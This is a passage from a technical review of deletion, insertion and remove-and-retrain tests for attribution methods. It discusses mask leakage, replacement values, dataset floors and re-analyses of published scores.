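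Hooker and colleagues also warn against using ROAR for models that ignore some of their inputs. One example is a decision stump, a one-question classifier, that could use either of two redundant features, A and D. If it uses A, a correct attribution gives D a score of zero, and the stump switches to D when it is retrained after A is removed. A random ranking can then beat the correct one, unless the experimenter recomputes the attribution after each round of retraining. Hooker and colleagues say deep networks don't have this problem because every feature can contribute to the prediction. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, arguing that redundancy can leave some informative features unused.

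### Sixteen features, four of them informative

Hooker and colleagues tested their method on artificial data in which the right ranking is known. Each example has 16 features, given by

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10,

and the label depends on whether z is positive. Here z is the signal, η is noise that all 16 features share, and ε is separate noise for each feature. All three follow a standard normal distribution. The lists a and d hold 16 fixed random numbers each, except that a is zero for the last 12 features, so only the first four contain the signal.

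In an experiment with a linear model, the input features were removed in the worst possible order, with the 12 uninformative ones first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held until 75% of the features were gone. This result suggests that a test without retraining can make a completely wrong ranking of the features look good.

On another reading of the formula, the 12 features are useful even though they contain no signal. They contain η, the noise that swamps the signal in the other four, so a linear model can use them to subtract that noise. In a two-feature version with x1 = z/10 + η and x2 = η, 10·(x1 − x2) recovers z exactly, although x2 by itself is useless for predicting the label. Setting x2 to zero leaves z + 10η, which has the same sign as z only 53% of the time. The fixed model in the experiment therefore relied on the "uninformative" features, and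 it lost accuracy early because they were removed. Retraining helps because the four informative features mix z and η in different proportions, so a new model can cancel the noise with those four alone.

Hooker and colleagues also remark that retrained accuracy may not fall until every feature in a redundant set has been removed. They measured accuracy at several removal levels so that a sudden drop would reveal such a set. But in the random-order test on ImageNet, most of the drop comes after 90% of the pixels are removed, where they took no measurements.

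### Rankings that do worse than random order

An attribution computed from the network should find important pixels better than chance. The table gives retrained accuracy on ImageNet for six of the rankings. The Sobel filter marks edges and does not use the network. Guided Backpropagation is a modified gradient, and VarGrad measures how much the gradient varies across 15 noisy copies of the image. Lower accuracy is better in the first three columns, and higher is better in the last.

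| Ranking | Top 10% removed | Top 50% removed | Top 90% removed | Only top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.65% | 69.13% | 63.53% | 63.60% |
| Sobel filter | 72.89% | 71.61% | 65.94% | 65.79% |
| Gradient | 72.94% | 70.97% | 66.75% | 67.63% |
| Integrated Gradients | 73.17% | 72.03% | 68.20% | 70.38% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 72.29% | 71.18% | 70.38% | 71.03% |
| VarGrad | 69.24% | 39.23% | 10.41% | 53.38% |

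The three ordinary attributions do worse than random order at almost every level of removal, while VarGrad does far better. But the three easily beat random order when the test keeps the top pixels instead of removing them. On all three datasets, switching from removing 90% of the pixels to keeping 10% exactly reverses the order of the five rankings other than VarGrad.

In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) found a similar split on CIFAR-10. With Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and DeepSHAP (an approximation of Shapley values), accuracy after retraining didn't drop until 70% of the pixels were removed. It dropped earlier with Grad-CAM and three other methods. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the methods with flat curves fail to identify important features. But the flat curves could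 also mean that the remaining pixels, or the pattern of gaps between them, still reveal the class.

### When the shape of the gap reveals the class

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) describes a task of deciding whether an object is on the left or right of a picture. A good attribution highlights the object, so the experimenter greys out the whole object. A retrained network can still infer the answer from the position of the grey patch, so accuracy stays high and the good attribution gets a very poor score.

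They express this with mutual information. Let C be the class, M the mask (the map of which pixels are removed) and x′ the altered image. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the experimenter wants to measure. The second is the information in the mask, and the third is the information the mask would add if the altered image were already known. In the left-or-right task, the remaining pixels give 0 bits and the mask gives 1. If the grey patch is visible, the mask adds nothing to the altered image, so the total is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit, enough for perfect accuracy. If the patch blends completely into the background, the mask adds 1 bit to the altered image, so the total is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

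To measure how much the masks alone reveal about an image's class, Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 masks without the images' pixel values. It reached almost 80% accuracy with masks from the most revealing attribution method, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. A second, small network identified the mean-coloured pixels in altered images almost without error, so filling in removed pixels with the mean colour does little to hide the mask. Class information in the masks may also have helped the networks that Carter and colleagues retrained on the remaining pixels.

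If a mask leaks information about the class, accuracy rises whether the experimenter removes the top pixels or keeps them. Higher accuracy counts against an attribution when the top pixels are removed, as in ROAR, and in its favour when they are kept, which would explain why the two tests give opposite orders on ImageNet. Random masks reveal nothing about the class, so random order gains an unfair advantage in ROAR.

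Rong and colleagues make the gaps harder to see by replacing each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. Neighbours above, below and to the sides each have a weight of 1/6, and diagonal ones have 1/12. If adjacent pixels are missing, the method solves for their values together. The table shows how this changed the rank correlations between tests of eight attribution methods, where 1 means two tests rank the methods identically.

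| Tests compared | Mean colour | Neighbour average |
|---|---|---|
| Most- and least-important-first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most- and least-important-first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most-important-first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least-important-first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Retraining no longer changed the rankings much, so Remove and Debias (ROAD) omits it. ROAD took 33 seconds per attribution method, compared with 65 minutes for ROAR. Agreement between the tests doesn't prove that they are right, because they could share a bias.

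### Clumps and scattered pixels

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) found that accuracy after retraining depends on how the removed pixels are arranged. The study removed 90% of the pixels from bird photographs in the CUB-200 dataset, without using the network to choose them. Retrained networks were 61.95% accurate when the removed pixels were scattered at random, but 5.33% accurate when they formed one random rectangle of the same total area. A network can fill in scattered gaps from neighbouring pixels, but a large rectangle can remove the whole bird.

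An attribution can therefore do well in ROAR just because its high scores form clumps. Song and colleagues tested this by blurring attribution maps. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the network, but it still improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. Smoothing also improved one of the methods that Zhang and colleagues tested. The same effect may explain part of VarGrad's large lead, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that VarGrad tended to remove whole objects.

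Removing a random rectangle of pixels causes a huge drop in retrained accuracy. The rectangle probably does cover pixels that the original network used, but it doesn't explain what the network did. This weakens the argument that a drop in retrained accuracy is good evidence for an attribution. Song and colleagues recommend reporting how smooth attribution maps are alongside their ROAR scores.

### Negative scores and partial retraining

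Cai and colleagues trace part of the problem to the signs of the scores. A pixel gets a negative score if it counts against the predicted class, often because it supports another class. Ranking from highest to lowest puts these pixels last, so they remain after 90% of the pixels are removed, and a retrained network can learn from them. In a handwritten 7, for example, the remaining pixels can form a 1. On MNIST, both ends of the Integrated Gradients ranking were informative, and the useless pixels were in the middle. Retrained accuracy was 97.02% after removing the top 90% and 98.99% after keeping only the top 10%, compared with 78.62% for a random order.

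Ranking by absolute size avoids this, and Hooker and colleagues had already found that squaring the scores made their three ordinary methods slightly better than random order. Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the top pixels instead, but they still replace the other pixels with a fixed value, so a revealing mask could raise their scores too.

They also varied how much of the network they retrained after removing pixels. The table gives accuracy with 90% of the pixels removed at random.

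| Dataset | Intact images | Full retraining | Fine-tuning all layers | Fine-tuning only the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.04% | 78.62% | 55.95% | 32.87% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.43% | 63.34% | 42.17% | 19.12% |
| STL10 | 80.91% | 60.19% | 33.86% | 15.30% |

Fine-tuning starts from the original network instead of from scratch. Networks that could adapt less recovered less accuracy from equally damaged images. Part of the difference comes from shorter training on fewer images. Fine-tuning all layers used 20% of the training set, and fine-tuning only the last layer used 10%. Cai and colleagues recommend changing only the last layer, because the rest of the network still processes the image as it did before. Fine-tuning the last layer is also about 100 times faster than full retraining.

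### Moving the whole image instead of deleting pixels

Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, object to deleting individual pixels. They argue that retrained accuracy drops only after every relevant pixel is gone, so the test can't distinguish a good attribution from a mediocre one. Their artificial data has 64 features, all averaging 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a variance of 0.3, so any single feature can classify about 97% of examples correctly. When they added increasing amounts of noise to a correct attribution, neither ROAR nor ROAD showed any difference.

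A test of rankings should give that result, because all 64 features are equally important, so every order is correct and the noise only breaks ties. Park and colleagues want to evaluate the direction of the attribution, meaning the relative sizes and signs of its scores. They concede that deleting pixels is acceptable if the aim is only to rank them.

GOAR subtracts a multiple of the attribution from the image, so every pixel changes a little. A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, then makes the result look natural again. The experimenter trains a new network on these images and counts how many have been misclassified at any multiple tried so far. Without the diffusion step, retrained networks learned from traces of the subtracted attribution, and every method scored worse than random.

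Park and colleagues compared each test's results with how well the attributions identified the truly important features, using three tabular datasets where the correct attributions were known. The correlations were 0.66 to 0.97 for GOAR and −0.87 to −0.63 for ROAR, so ROAR tended to give worse attributions better scores. GOAR's drawback is that it depends on the diffusion model, which takes time to run and can fail to remove some traces.

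### Training once on random gaps

In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) fine-tune the network once on inputs with features removed at random, then use it to test every attribution. This avoids training on masks that come from an attribution. When testing, they remove a random selection of the top-ranked features, and never more than they removed during fine-tuning.

The method was tested by replacing more and more of an attribution with noise, which should make the attribution steadily worse. The table shows the correlation between the attribution's known quality and the test results when important features are removed, where −1 is a perfect result. R-Fidelity also removes random selections but skips the fine-tuning.

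| Dataset and attribution | No retraining | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, Grad-CAM | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

ROAR got the order almost exactly backwards for Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100. A bias toward clumps would have favoured the clean maps, so information leaking through the mask is a more likely cause. R-Fidelity matches F-Fidelity in the other three rows, which suggests that removing fewer features explains most of the result there. The limit on removal also makes redundancy harder to study, because the test may stop before it removes the last group of features the model can use.

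Researchers still use full retraining. Sarpong and Commey rate ROAR among the more defensible tests but note that the compute it requires has limited it to small experiments. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), removing half the pixels according to the best ranking lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 30% after retraining. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) applies ROAR to data on incomes and credit card defaults, averaging the attributions into one ranking for the whole dataset. Every example then loses the same features, so the mask can't reveal the class, but the test no longer evaluates explanations of individual predictions.

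## One ResNet-50 and eleven replacement values

Retraining adapts a network to inputs with missing features, but the deletion curve then describes the retrained network rather than the original. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) kept the network, photographs and attributions the same and varied only the replacement value. The deletion test's ranking of the attribution methods changed with that value.

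### Eleven ways to fill a gap

Picard and colleagues used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They scored more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs and compared replacement values across 14,000 explanations.

| Type | Replacement values |
|---|---|
| One colour | Zero, a random colour, the dataset's mean, the dataset's median, the image's own mean |
| Noise | Uniform, normal |
| Shuffled pixels | From the whole image, from the surrounding area |
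| Scrambled frequencies | Magnitudes, phases |

The method in the last row treats an image as a sum of waves and shuffles either their strengths (magnitudes) or their positions (phases). Blur isn't on the list, although Møller and colleagues still used it for insertion in 2026, following the RISE convention.

The deletion ranking depended so heavily on the replacement value that Picard and colleagues consider it unreliable for comparing attribution methods. The insertion ranking was much more stable. They repeated the test on a vision transformer with nine replacement values and 6,000 explanations. The deletion ranking was as unstable as before, and the insertion ranking was less stable than on the ResNet-50.

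They plot these shifts but do not quantify them. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, counted the rankings in a similar experiment. They used 100 ImageNet photographs and 40 set-ups, combining five replacement values, four sizes of image piece and two versions of ResNet-50. Ranking the same few methods by deletion gave 17 different orders, and ranking them by least-important-first removal gave 23. The table gives the order of three methods under two of the replacement values.

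| Rank | Deletion, pieces of other photographs | Deletion, diffusion model | Least important first, pieces of other photographs | Least important first, diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Integrated Gradients | LRP | LRP | Integrated Gradients |
| 2 | LRP | Gradient | Gradient | LRP |
| 3 | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients | Gradient |

Changing the replacement value moves Integrated Gradients from first to last in the deletion test and from last to first in the other.

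### Two features are enough to change the best order

The instability can occur even in a linear model, such as one with the output 2·x1 + x2. When x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 2, the output is 3. The gradient consists of the weights, 2 and 1, and ranks x1 first. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives 1 and 2, which ranks x2 first. The table compares the two orders under four replacements, using the average value of the noise.

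| Replacement | Outputs, x1 first | Outputs, x2 first | Score, x1 first | Score, x2 first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 3, 2, 0 | 3, 1, 0 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| −2 | 3, −2, −6 | 3, −1, −6 | −1.75 | −1.25 |
| Original value plus noise from 0 to 1 | 3, 4, 4.5 | 3, 3.5, 4.5 | 3.88 | 3.63 |
| Original value minus noise from 0 to 1 | 3, 2, 1.5 | 3, 2.5, 1.5 | 2.13 | 2.38 |

When removed features are replaced with zeros, removing a feature from a linear model lowers the output by the feature's weight times its value. Each feature stays removed in every later step, so the features that cause the largest drops should be removed first. Picard and colleagues prove that gradient times input is therefore optimal for any linear model, as are Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE, which produce the same ranking.

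Their second proof covers adding noise to a feature. The original value stays in the input, so only the weights determine the best order. They conclude that ranking by the gradient, largest first, is optimal, but the order should be reversed. The noise averages +0.5, so it raises the output when the weights are positive, and starting with the smallest weight gives the lowest score. Their result would hold if the noise were subtracted. If the noise averaged zero, the average output would stay at 3 and every ranking would tie.

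The noise in their experiment also replaced the pixels instead of being added to them. The −2 row is closer to practice. Replacing a feature with a fixed value c lowers the output by the weight times (value − c), so the best order can change with c. After the usual scaling of ImageNet images, 0 is the mean colour and black is about −2. In this example, switching from the mean colour to black reverses the best order, which supports their general conclusion without relying on the faulty proof.

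### Removing information without confusing the network

Picard and colleagues propose that a replacement value should remove as much information as possible while keeping the altered image close to the training distribution. They measure the first requirement by the average logit, which should fall as more of the image is replaced. They measure the second by the distance from the network's internal representation of the altered image to the nearest representation of a training image. A larger distance means the altered image is more off-distribution.

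None of the eleven replacement values did well on both measures. Those that lowered the logits most also pushed the images furthest from the training data. Part of this trade-off may come from the measurements, because a strange pattern can lower a network's logits even if it covers nothing important. The first measure therefore includes some drop caused by the pattern itself rather than by removed information.

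A fully replaced image isn't always neutral either. Picard and colleagues tested the ResNet-50 on images made up entirely of replacement values, and it confidently assigned several of them to a class. Gomez and colleagues found that blacking out 40% of a bird photograph was enough to move a ResNet-50's representation far from those of intact images. Blurring seemed to move it less.

Picard and colleagues then worked out which steps contribute most to the area under each curve. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from strongly off-distribution inputs, while most of the deletion score came from inputs still close to the training data. Insertion starts from an image containing only the replacement value, so it favours methods whose first few inserted pixels make the image resemble the training data again. They think this explains why the insertion ranking is so stable and regard it as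 a reason to distrust insertion.

The result for deletion is less reassuring than it seems. Suppose the output stays at 1 until 10% of the pixels are gone and then falls to 0. The whole area under the curve comes from nearly intact images, but the score depends on the drop at 10%, which an unfamiliar replacement value could have caused.

### An image that is blank to the network

Picard and colleagues object that a diffusion model, which could fill each gap with something plausible, may restore the evidence that the test removed. Suppose a network recognises a husky by the snow around it. The deletion test removes the snow first, and the diffusion model uses the rest of the photograph to fill the gap with more snow. In another example, a random mask and a structured one lead to almost the same reconstruction, so two very different rankings would get similar deletion scores.

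Blücher and colleagues have evidence in favour of diffusion models. On a vision transformer, filling the gaps with a diffusion model had nearly the same effect as leaving the patches out, which can't restore anything. But they removed patches at random, while the husky problem arises when a ranking removes all the snow.

Picard and colleagues conclude that the replacement should depend on the network, not the photograph. They search for an image that sets every value in the network's second-to-last layer to zero. The logits then equal the last layer's biases and contain no evidence from the image. To keep the image fairly natural, they fix the strength of each frequency at the dataset's average and adjust only the phases. The images they made for nine ImageNet networks look very different from one another.

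This image achieved a better trade-off than the other replacement values. It had an advantage because both measurements use the network's internal values, which the search controls directly. Picard and colleagues don't test whether the image leads to more accurate rankings, which would require a model whose important features are known. They acknowledge that the search may not find the best image. An image that is blank on its own may not stay blank when pieces of it are mixed with a photograph. Using a different replacement for each network also makes the networks' curves harder to compare.

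### Flat and steep curves that come from the replacement

The replacement value can make a model look redundant, or dependent on a few features, when it is neither. Suppose an additive model has four equally important features. If the replacement leaves 70% of each feature's contribution in place, the model looks redundant. If it removes the whole contribution and also halves the output with each feature replaced, because the input looks stranger, the model looks dependent on a few features.

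| Features replaced | Clean removal | Leaky replacement | Jarring replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Deletion score | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.26 |

Blurring often leaves some information in the image. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, could still roughly tell what was in ImageNet photographs after blurring them completely. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) reports that filling each segment of an image with that segment's mean colour also left information behind. It hid less from a classifier than using one colour for every segment, and it hid even less as the segments got smaller. If each segment were a single pixel, this replacement would change nothing, and every network would have a flat curve.

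The floor can help reveal a leak, because a leaky replacement can leave the output high even at the end of the curve, whereas the redundant dog classifier's output still falls to zero.

Blücher and colleagues measured the effect on real networks by removing pieces of each image in random order. The output fell fastest when they filled the gaps with pieces of other photographs and slowest when they used the diffusion model. The replacement value changed the area under the deletion curve the most, with a spread of 0.188 by their measure, compared with 0.074 for the number of pieces, 0.055 for the network and 0.037 for the shape of the pieces.

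A replacement value that disrupts one network can be harmless to another. One of the two ResNet-50s tested was trained with a newer procedure that altered the training images more heavily. It stayed confident when much of the image was replaced by the mean colour, while the standard version did not.

A steep random-order curve could mean that the replacement value itself disrupts the network, or that the network needs nearly all of its input, as the AND model does. Repeating the test with another replacement value helps distinguish these explanations, because the curve should stay steep if the network needs the removed input.

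### Convolutional networks and transformers

Jain and colleagues compared a convolutional ResNet-50 with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They removed squares of 16 by 16 pixels by blacking them out for the ResNet-50 and leaving them out of the transformer's input.

The ResNet-50 quickly changed its predictions, even when the least relevant squares were removed first. Many of its new answers, such as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" and "maze", matched the pattern of black squares. With a quarter of the image gone, its answers had little to do with the picture. The transformer usually kept its original answer or gave a related one, such as "sea slug" for a flatworm.

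Leaving patches out disrupts the model less than blacking them out, so this comparison favours the transformer. Jain and colleagues therefore also tested ViT-S with blacked-out patches. It did worse than before but still much better than the ResNet-50, which agrees with Naseer and colleagues' results on blacked-out patches.

The difference affects whether a deletion test can distinguish a good explanation from a poor one. Jain and colleagues removed patches according to four rankings: the network's own LIME explanation, one from a second copy of the network, one from the other architecture, and a random order. On the ResNet-50, all four changed the predictions at about the same rate. On the transformer, its own explanation changed them most and the random order changed them little. Retraining the ResNet-50 on images with half the patches missing made its own explanation stand out from the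 other rankings too.

Transformers still have the problem to some extent. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a transformer that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan. Blacking out irrelevant areas changed its answer to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. Changing the replacement value gave inconsistent results across their medical datasets. They had more success with a linear correction to the logits, trained so that the model gives the same answer for an altered input as for the intact one.

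That correction takes little compute because it leaves the original network unchanged, but it could distort a deletion curve. The correction is trained to keep the original answer even when the evidence for that answer is gone.

### Combining both removal orders

Blücher and colleagues suggest a remedy that doesn't require a perfect replacement value. They combine the deletion curve and the least-important-first curve into one score, the area between them. Samek and colleagues had proposed a similar measure, but few researchers had used it.

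If R is the area under the random-order curve, a deletion score can be at most R below random, and a least-important-first score can be at most 1 − R above it. With a jarring replacement and an R of 0.1, deletion has a range of only 0.1 to separate good methods from random order, while the opposite order has 0.9. With a gentle replacement and an R of 0.8, the ranges are 0.8 and 0.2. The two ranges always add to 1, so the combined score has the same theoretical range under any replacement.

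The experiments fit this reasoning. Across the 40 set-ups, the gaps between methods widened as R increased under deletion (a correlation of 0.88) and narrowed as R increased under the opposite order (−0.92). The combined score produced only 7 different rankings, which differed only in the order of neighbouring methods near the bottom. The variance of LRP's combined score across set-ups was 0.0005, compared with 0.0110 and 0.0128 for the separate orders.

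Using the same replacement value to compute an attribution and to test it gives the attribution a modest advantage. Shapley values had a combined score of 0.47 when the replacements matched and 0.40 with the worst mismatch, both higher than LRP's 0.35.

Picard and colleagues tried the combined score on their ResNet-50 with ten replacement values and 12 attribution methods, and report that the ranking was as unstable as before. They suggest that Blücher and colleagues hadn't included replacements that remove a lot of information. That explanation seems doubtful, because Blücher and colleagues included pieces of other photographs, which made the output fall faster than any other replacement in their study. The number of methods may matter more. Twelve methods form 66 pairs that can change places, compared with 15 for six methods, and small differences in score are easily reversed.

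A later comparison supports this explanation. *MambaLIFT* (2026) introduces an attribution method for image classifiers built on the Mamba architecture and tests it with the combined score, measured in logits, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. On the smaller of two networks, with the mean colour as the replacement, the method scored 4.16 and an LRP variant scored 3.88. The 95% confidence interval for this lead was 0.22 to 0.35. With blur, the interval was 0.00 to 0.12. On the larger network, the lead was small with the mean colour and indistinguishable from zero with blur. Integrated Gradients trailed by about 1 point or more with both replacements. The combined score can therefore reliably identify large differences between methods, but comparisons between methods with similar scores still depend on the replacement value.

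The combined score is also less useful for studying the network itself. Areas of 0.9 and 0.5 give the same score as areas of 0.5 and 0.1, although the first pair of curves stays much higher.

Researchers who choose the settings after seeing the results can exploit this instability. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* treats this as an attack on the evaluation and finds that seemingly harmless changes to the settings can greatly alter the outcome. As a defence, it proposes ranking the methods across many settings instead of just one.

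## The same methods scored on datasets of different kinds

Changing the dataset alters the number of classes, the image size, the model's initial confidence, and sometimes the unit on the vertical axis. Papers often print deletion scores for several datasets side by side, and a reader can easily mistake the effects of these changes for differences in explanation quality.

Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*, tested nine attribution methods on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and larger photographs (ImageNet). They used a small convolutional network for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and VGG16 for ImageNet. They blacked out the most important pixels first and averaged the area under the curve over 100 images from each dataset. The table gives the results for five of the methods, with standard deviations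 in brackets.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.120 (0.01) | 0.124 (0.07) | 0.044 (0.05) |
| LRP | 0.120 (0.01) | 0.127 (0.11) | 0.014 (0.02) |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.126 (0.01) | 0.148 (0.17) | 0.029 (0.04) |
| Grad-CAM | 0.297 (0.20) | 0.153 (0.12) | 0.139 (0.12) |
| LIME | 0.388 (0.21) | 0.221 (0.19) | 0.051 (0.05) |

All nine methods score lower, and so apparently better, on ImageNet than on MNIST. But RISE ties for first on MNIST, comes first on CIFAR-10, and comes only fifth on ImageNet, even though it gets its lowest score there.

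Bodria and colleagues suggest that larger images contain more information, which makes it easier to lower the network's accuracy. Insertion scores also fall, from 0.978 to 0.61 to 0.50 for RISE, which Bodria and colleagues attribute to larger images needing more pixels. However, the horizontal axis shows the fraction of pixels, not their number. Lower starting confidence would shrink both the deletion and insertion areas, whatever the size of the image. The insertion score of 0.978 shows that the MNIST network was almost certain of its answers, because the area can't exceed the curve's highest point. The other two scores are compatible with much lower starting confidence.

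### Ten classes or a thousand

A classifier's probabilities on a blank image sum to 1, so they average 0.1 per class with ten classes and 0.001 with a thousand, even if the classifier favors some classes. If the test images are spread evenly over the classes, the average deletion curve ends at that value.

Most of RISE's 0.120 on MNIST could therefore come from the floor of 0.1. If the curve starts at 1, the part of the score above the floor is (0.120 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1) = 0.022 of the range between the floor and 1. The next table shows every score with the same correction.

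| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.022 | 0.027 | 0.043 |
| LRP | 0.022 | 0.030 | 0.013 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.029 | 0.053 | 0.028 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.219 | 0.059 | 0.138 |
| LIME | 0.320 | 0.134 | 0.050 |

RISE now has its worst score on ImageNet, so the number of classes can explain all of its apparent improvement. LIME still improves greatly, which needs another explanation.

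The correction is rough. If VGG16 started at 0.7 instead of 1, RISE's corrected ImageNet score would rise to 0.062. A curve can also dip below its floor, because the network may mistake a half-blacked-out frog for a truck but favour no class when the image is blank. The assumed floor seems about right on MNIST. If the network had labelled a blank image as one digit, images of that digit would have scored much higher than the rest, and the standard deviation for RISE and LRP would almost certainly have been larger than 0.01.

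### Removing black from black

MNIST digits are usually white on a black background, and the strokes cover only about a fifth of the pixels. Blacking out a background pixel changes nothing. Once the strokes are gone, the image is blank and the curve stays at its lowest value.

This limits how badly a ranking that puts the strokes first can score. Even if the network's confidence stayed at 1 until the last stroke pixel was removed and only then fell to 0.1, the score would be about 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. LIME and Grad-CAM both score worse than that, so they must often have ranked background pixels above parts of the digit.

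LIME scores segments of an image instead of single pixels. Bodria and colleagues found that its standard segmentation can treat a small image as one segment. Every pixel then gets the same score, and the order of removal depends on how the software breaks ties. Grad-CAM enlarges a coarse map to the size of the image, so it has trouble separating a thin stroke from the background beside it. Both problems should matter less on large photographs, which is consistent with LIME's improvement.

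Integrated Gradients with a black baseline, by contrast, has an advantage because it multiplies by each pixel's difference from black, so background pixels score zero and aren't removed early. LRP multiplies by the pixel's value, which has the same effect if the network receives black as zero. Ranking pixels by brightness, without using the network, would also remove the strokes first. A good MNIST score is therefore weak evidence that a method has found what the network relies on. Black fill also can't test whether the network treats empty background as evidence, which Bach and colleagues could test by flipping pixels.

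### The same network in two papers

Petsiuk and colleagues also scored RISE, LIME and Grad-CAM on ImageNet with VGG16 and black fill, so their results should be close to those in the survey.

| Method | Petsiuk and colleagues | Bodria and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.098 | 0.044 |
| LIME | 0.101 | 0.051 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.109 | 0.139 |

The gap of 0.054 for RISE is about two thirds as large as the survey's gap between MNIST and ImageNet. With a standard deviation of 0.05 and 100 images, the standard error is 0.005, so random sampling is unlikely to explain the gap. The papers may differ in how they selected or prepared images, or in the settings they used for the attribution methods. A constant difference in scale can't be the whole explanation, since Grad-CAM's score is higher in the survey while the other two methods' scores are lower.

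Neither set of scores includes a score for removing features in random order, so it is also hard to say whether 0.044 is good. *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (2022) found that most of the methods it tested on ImageNet with a ResNet-18 had deletion scores no better than a random mask's.

### Photographs, reading questions and maps of matter

Sum-of-Parts (SOP) adds up predictions from groups of patches or words. The scores that You and colleagues report for it are even harder to compare across datasets. For ImageNet and the reading questions in MultiRC, they divide the highest class probability by its value on the full input. For CosmoGrid's simulated maps of matter, they use squared error.

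| Dataset | Output | SOP's deletion score | Range of the other methods | Better direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,000 classes | 0.109 | 0.210 to 0.708 | Lower |
| MultiRC | 2 classes | 0.949 | 0.710 to 0.920 | Lower |
| CosmoGrid | 2 physical quantities | 0.027 | 0.023 to 0.036 | Higher |

SOP's lowest score of the three, 0.027 on CosmoGrid, is an error, so a low value counts against the ranking. Its size also depends on the units, since doubling the units of a squared error changes it by a factor of four. To interpret it, a reader needs the error on full and blank maps. The backbone's error on full maps is 0.009, but You and colleagues don't report the error on a blank map. If that error were 0.045, SOP's average would be halfway between the two. If it were 0.189, SOP's average would be only a tenth of the way up. Their CosmoGrid column also has the unexplained matches between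 insertion and deletion.

MultiRC scores have a high floor because the dataset has only two classes. The larger probability can't fall below 0.5, so the lowest possible score is 0.5 divided by the starting probability. The table rescales the MultiRC scores of SOP and LIME for different possible starting probabilities, with 0 as the floor and 1 as the starting output.

| Starting probability | Lowest possible score | SOP (0.949), rescaled | LIME (0.778), rescaled |
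|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.56 |

SOP keeps at least 80% of its available height in every row, compared with about 11% on ImageNet, so the floor explains only a small part of the difference. The comparison is less clear for LIME, because it depends on the starting probability on MultiRC. LIME's ImageNet score of 0.476 barely changes when rescaled, so LIME does better on MultiRC than on ImageNet only if that starting probability is below about 0.87. It could well be low, since the MultiRC backbone gets 32% of questions wrong.

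If the curve followed the initially predicted class instead of whichever class scored highest, it could fall below 0.5 for an individual question. Its average on blank inputs would still be 0.5 if the model initially predicted the two classes equally often.

Dividing by the model's output on the full input also means scores can exceed 1. If a model gives its answer a probability of 0.70 on the full passage and 0.75 on part of it, the relative output is 1.07. SOP's insertion score on MultiRC is 1.018, so on average it was slightly more confident on partial passages than on complete ones.

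### A scoring rule that doesn't fit the score

Like the 0.014 from the finer-grained test, SOP's ImageNet score of 0.109 is too low if every wrong prediction counts as 1. Suppose the test has ten points, from the full image down to groups that keep 10% of it. The point for the full image is 1. The backbone is wrong on 9.7% of full images, so the next seven points should average at least about 0.097. SOP is wrong on 26.7% of images when its groups keep 20%, so the last two should average at least about 0.267. The score would then be at least

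(1 + 7 × 0.097 + 2 × 0.267) / 10 = 0.22,

twice the published value. The README in the code repository from You and colleagues gives src/sop/run as the folder with the scripts they ran. Anyone who wants to reuse the score should check there how the program treats wrong predictions.

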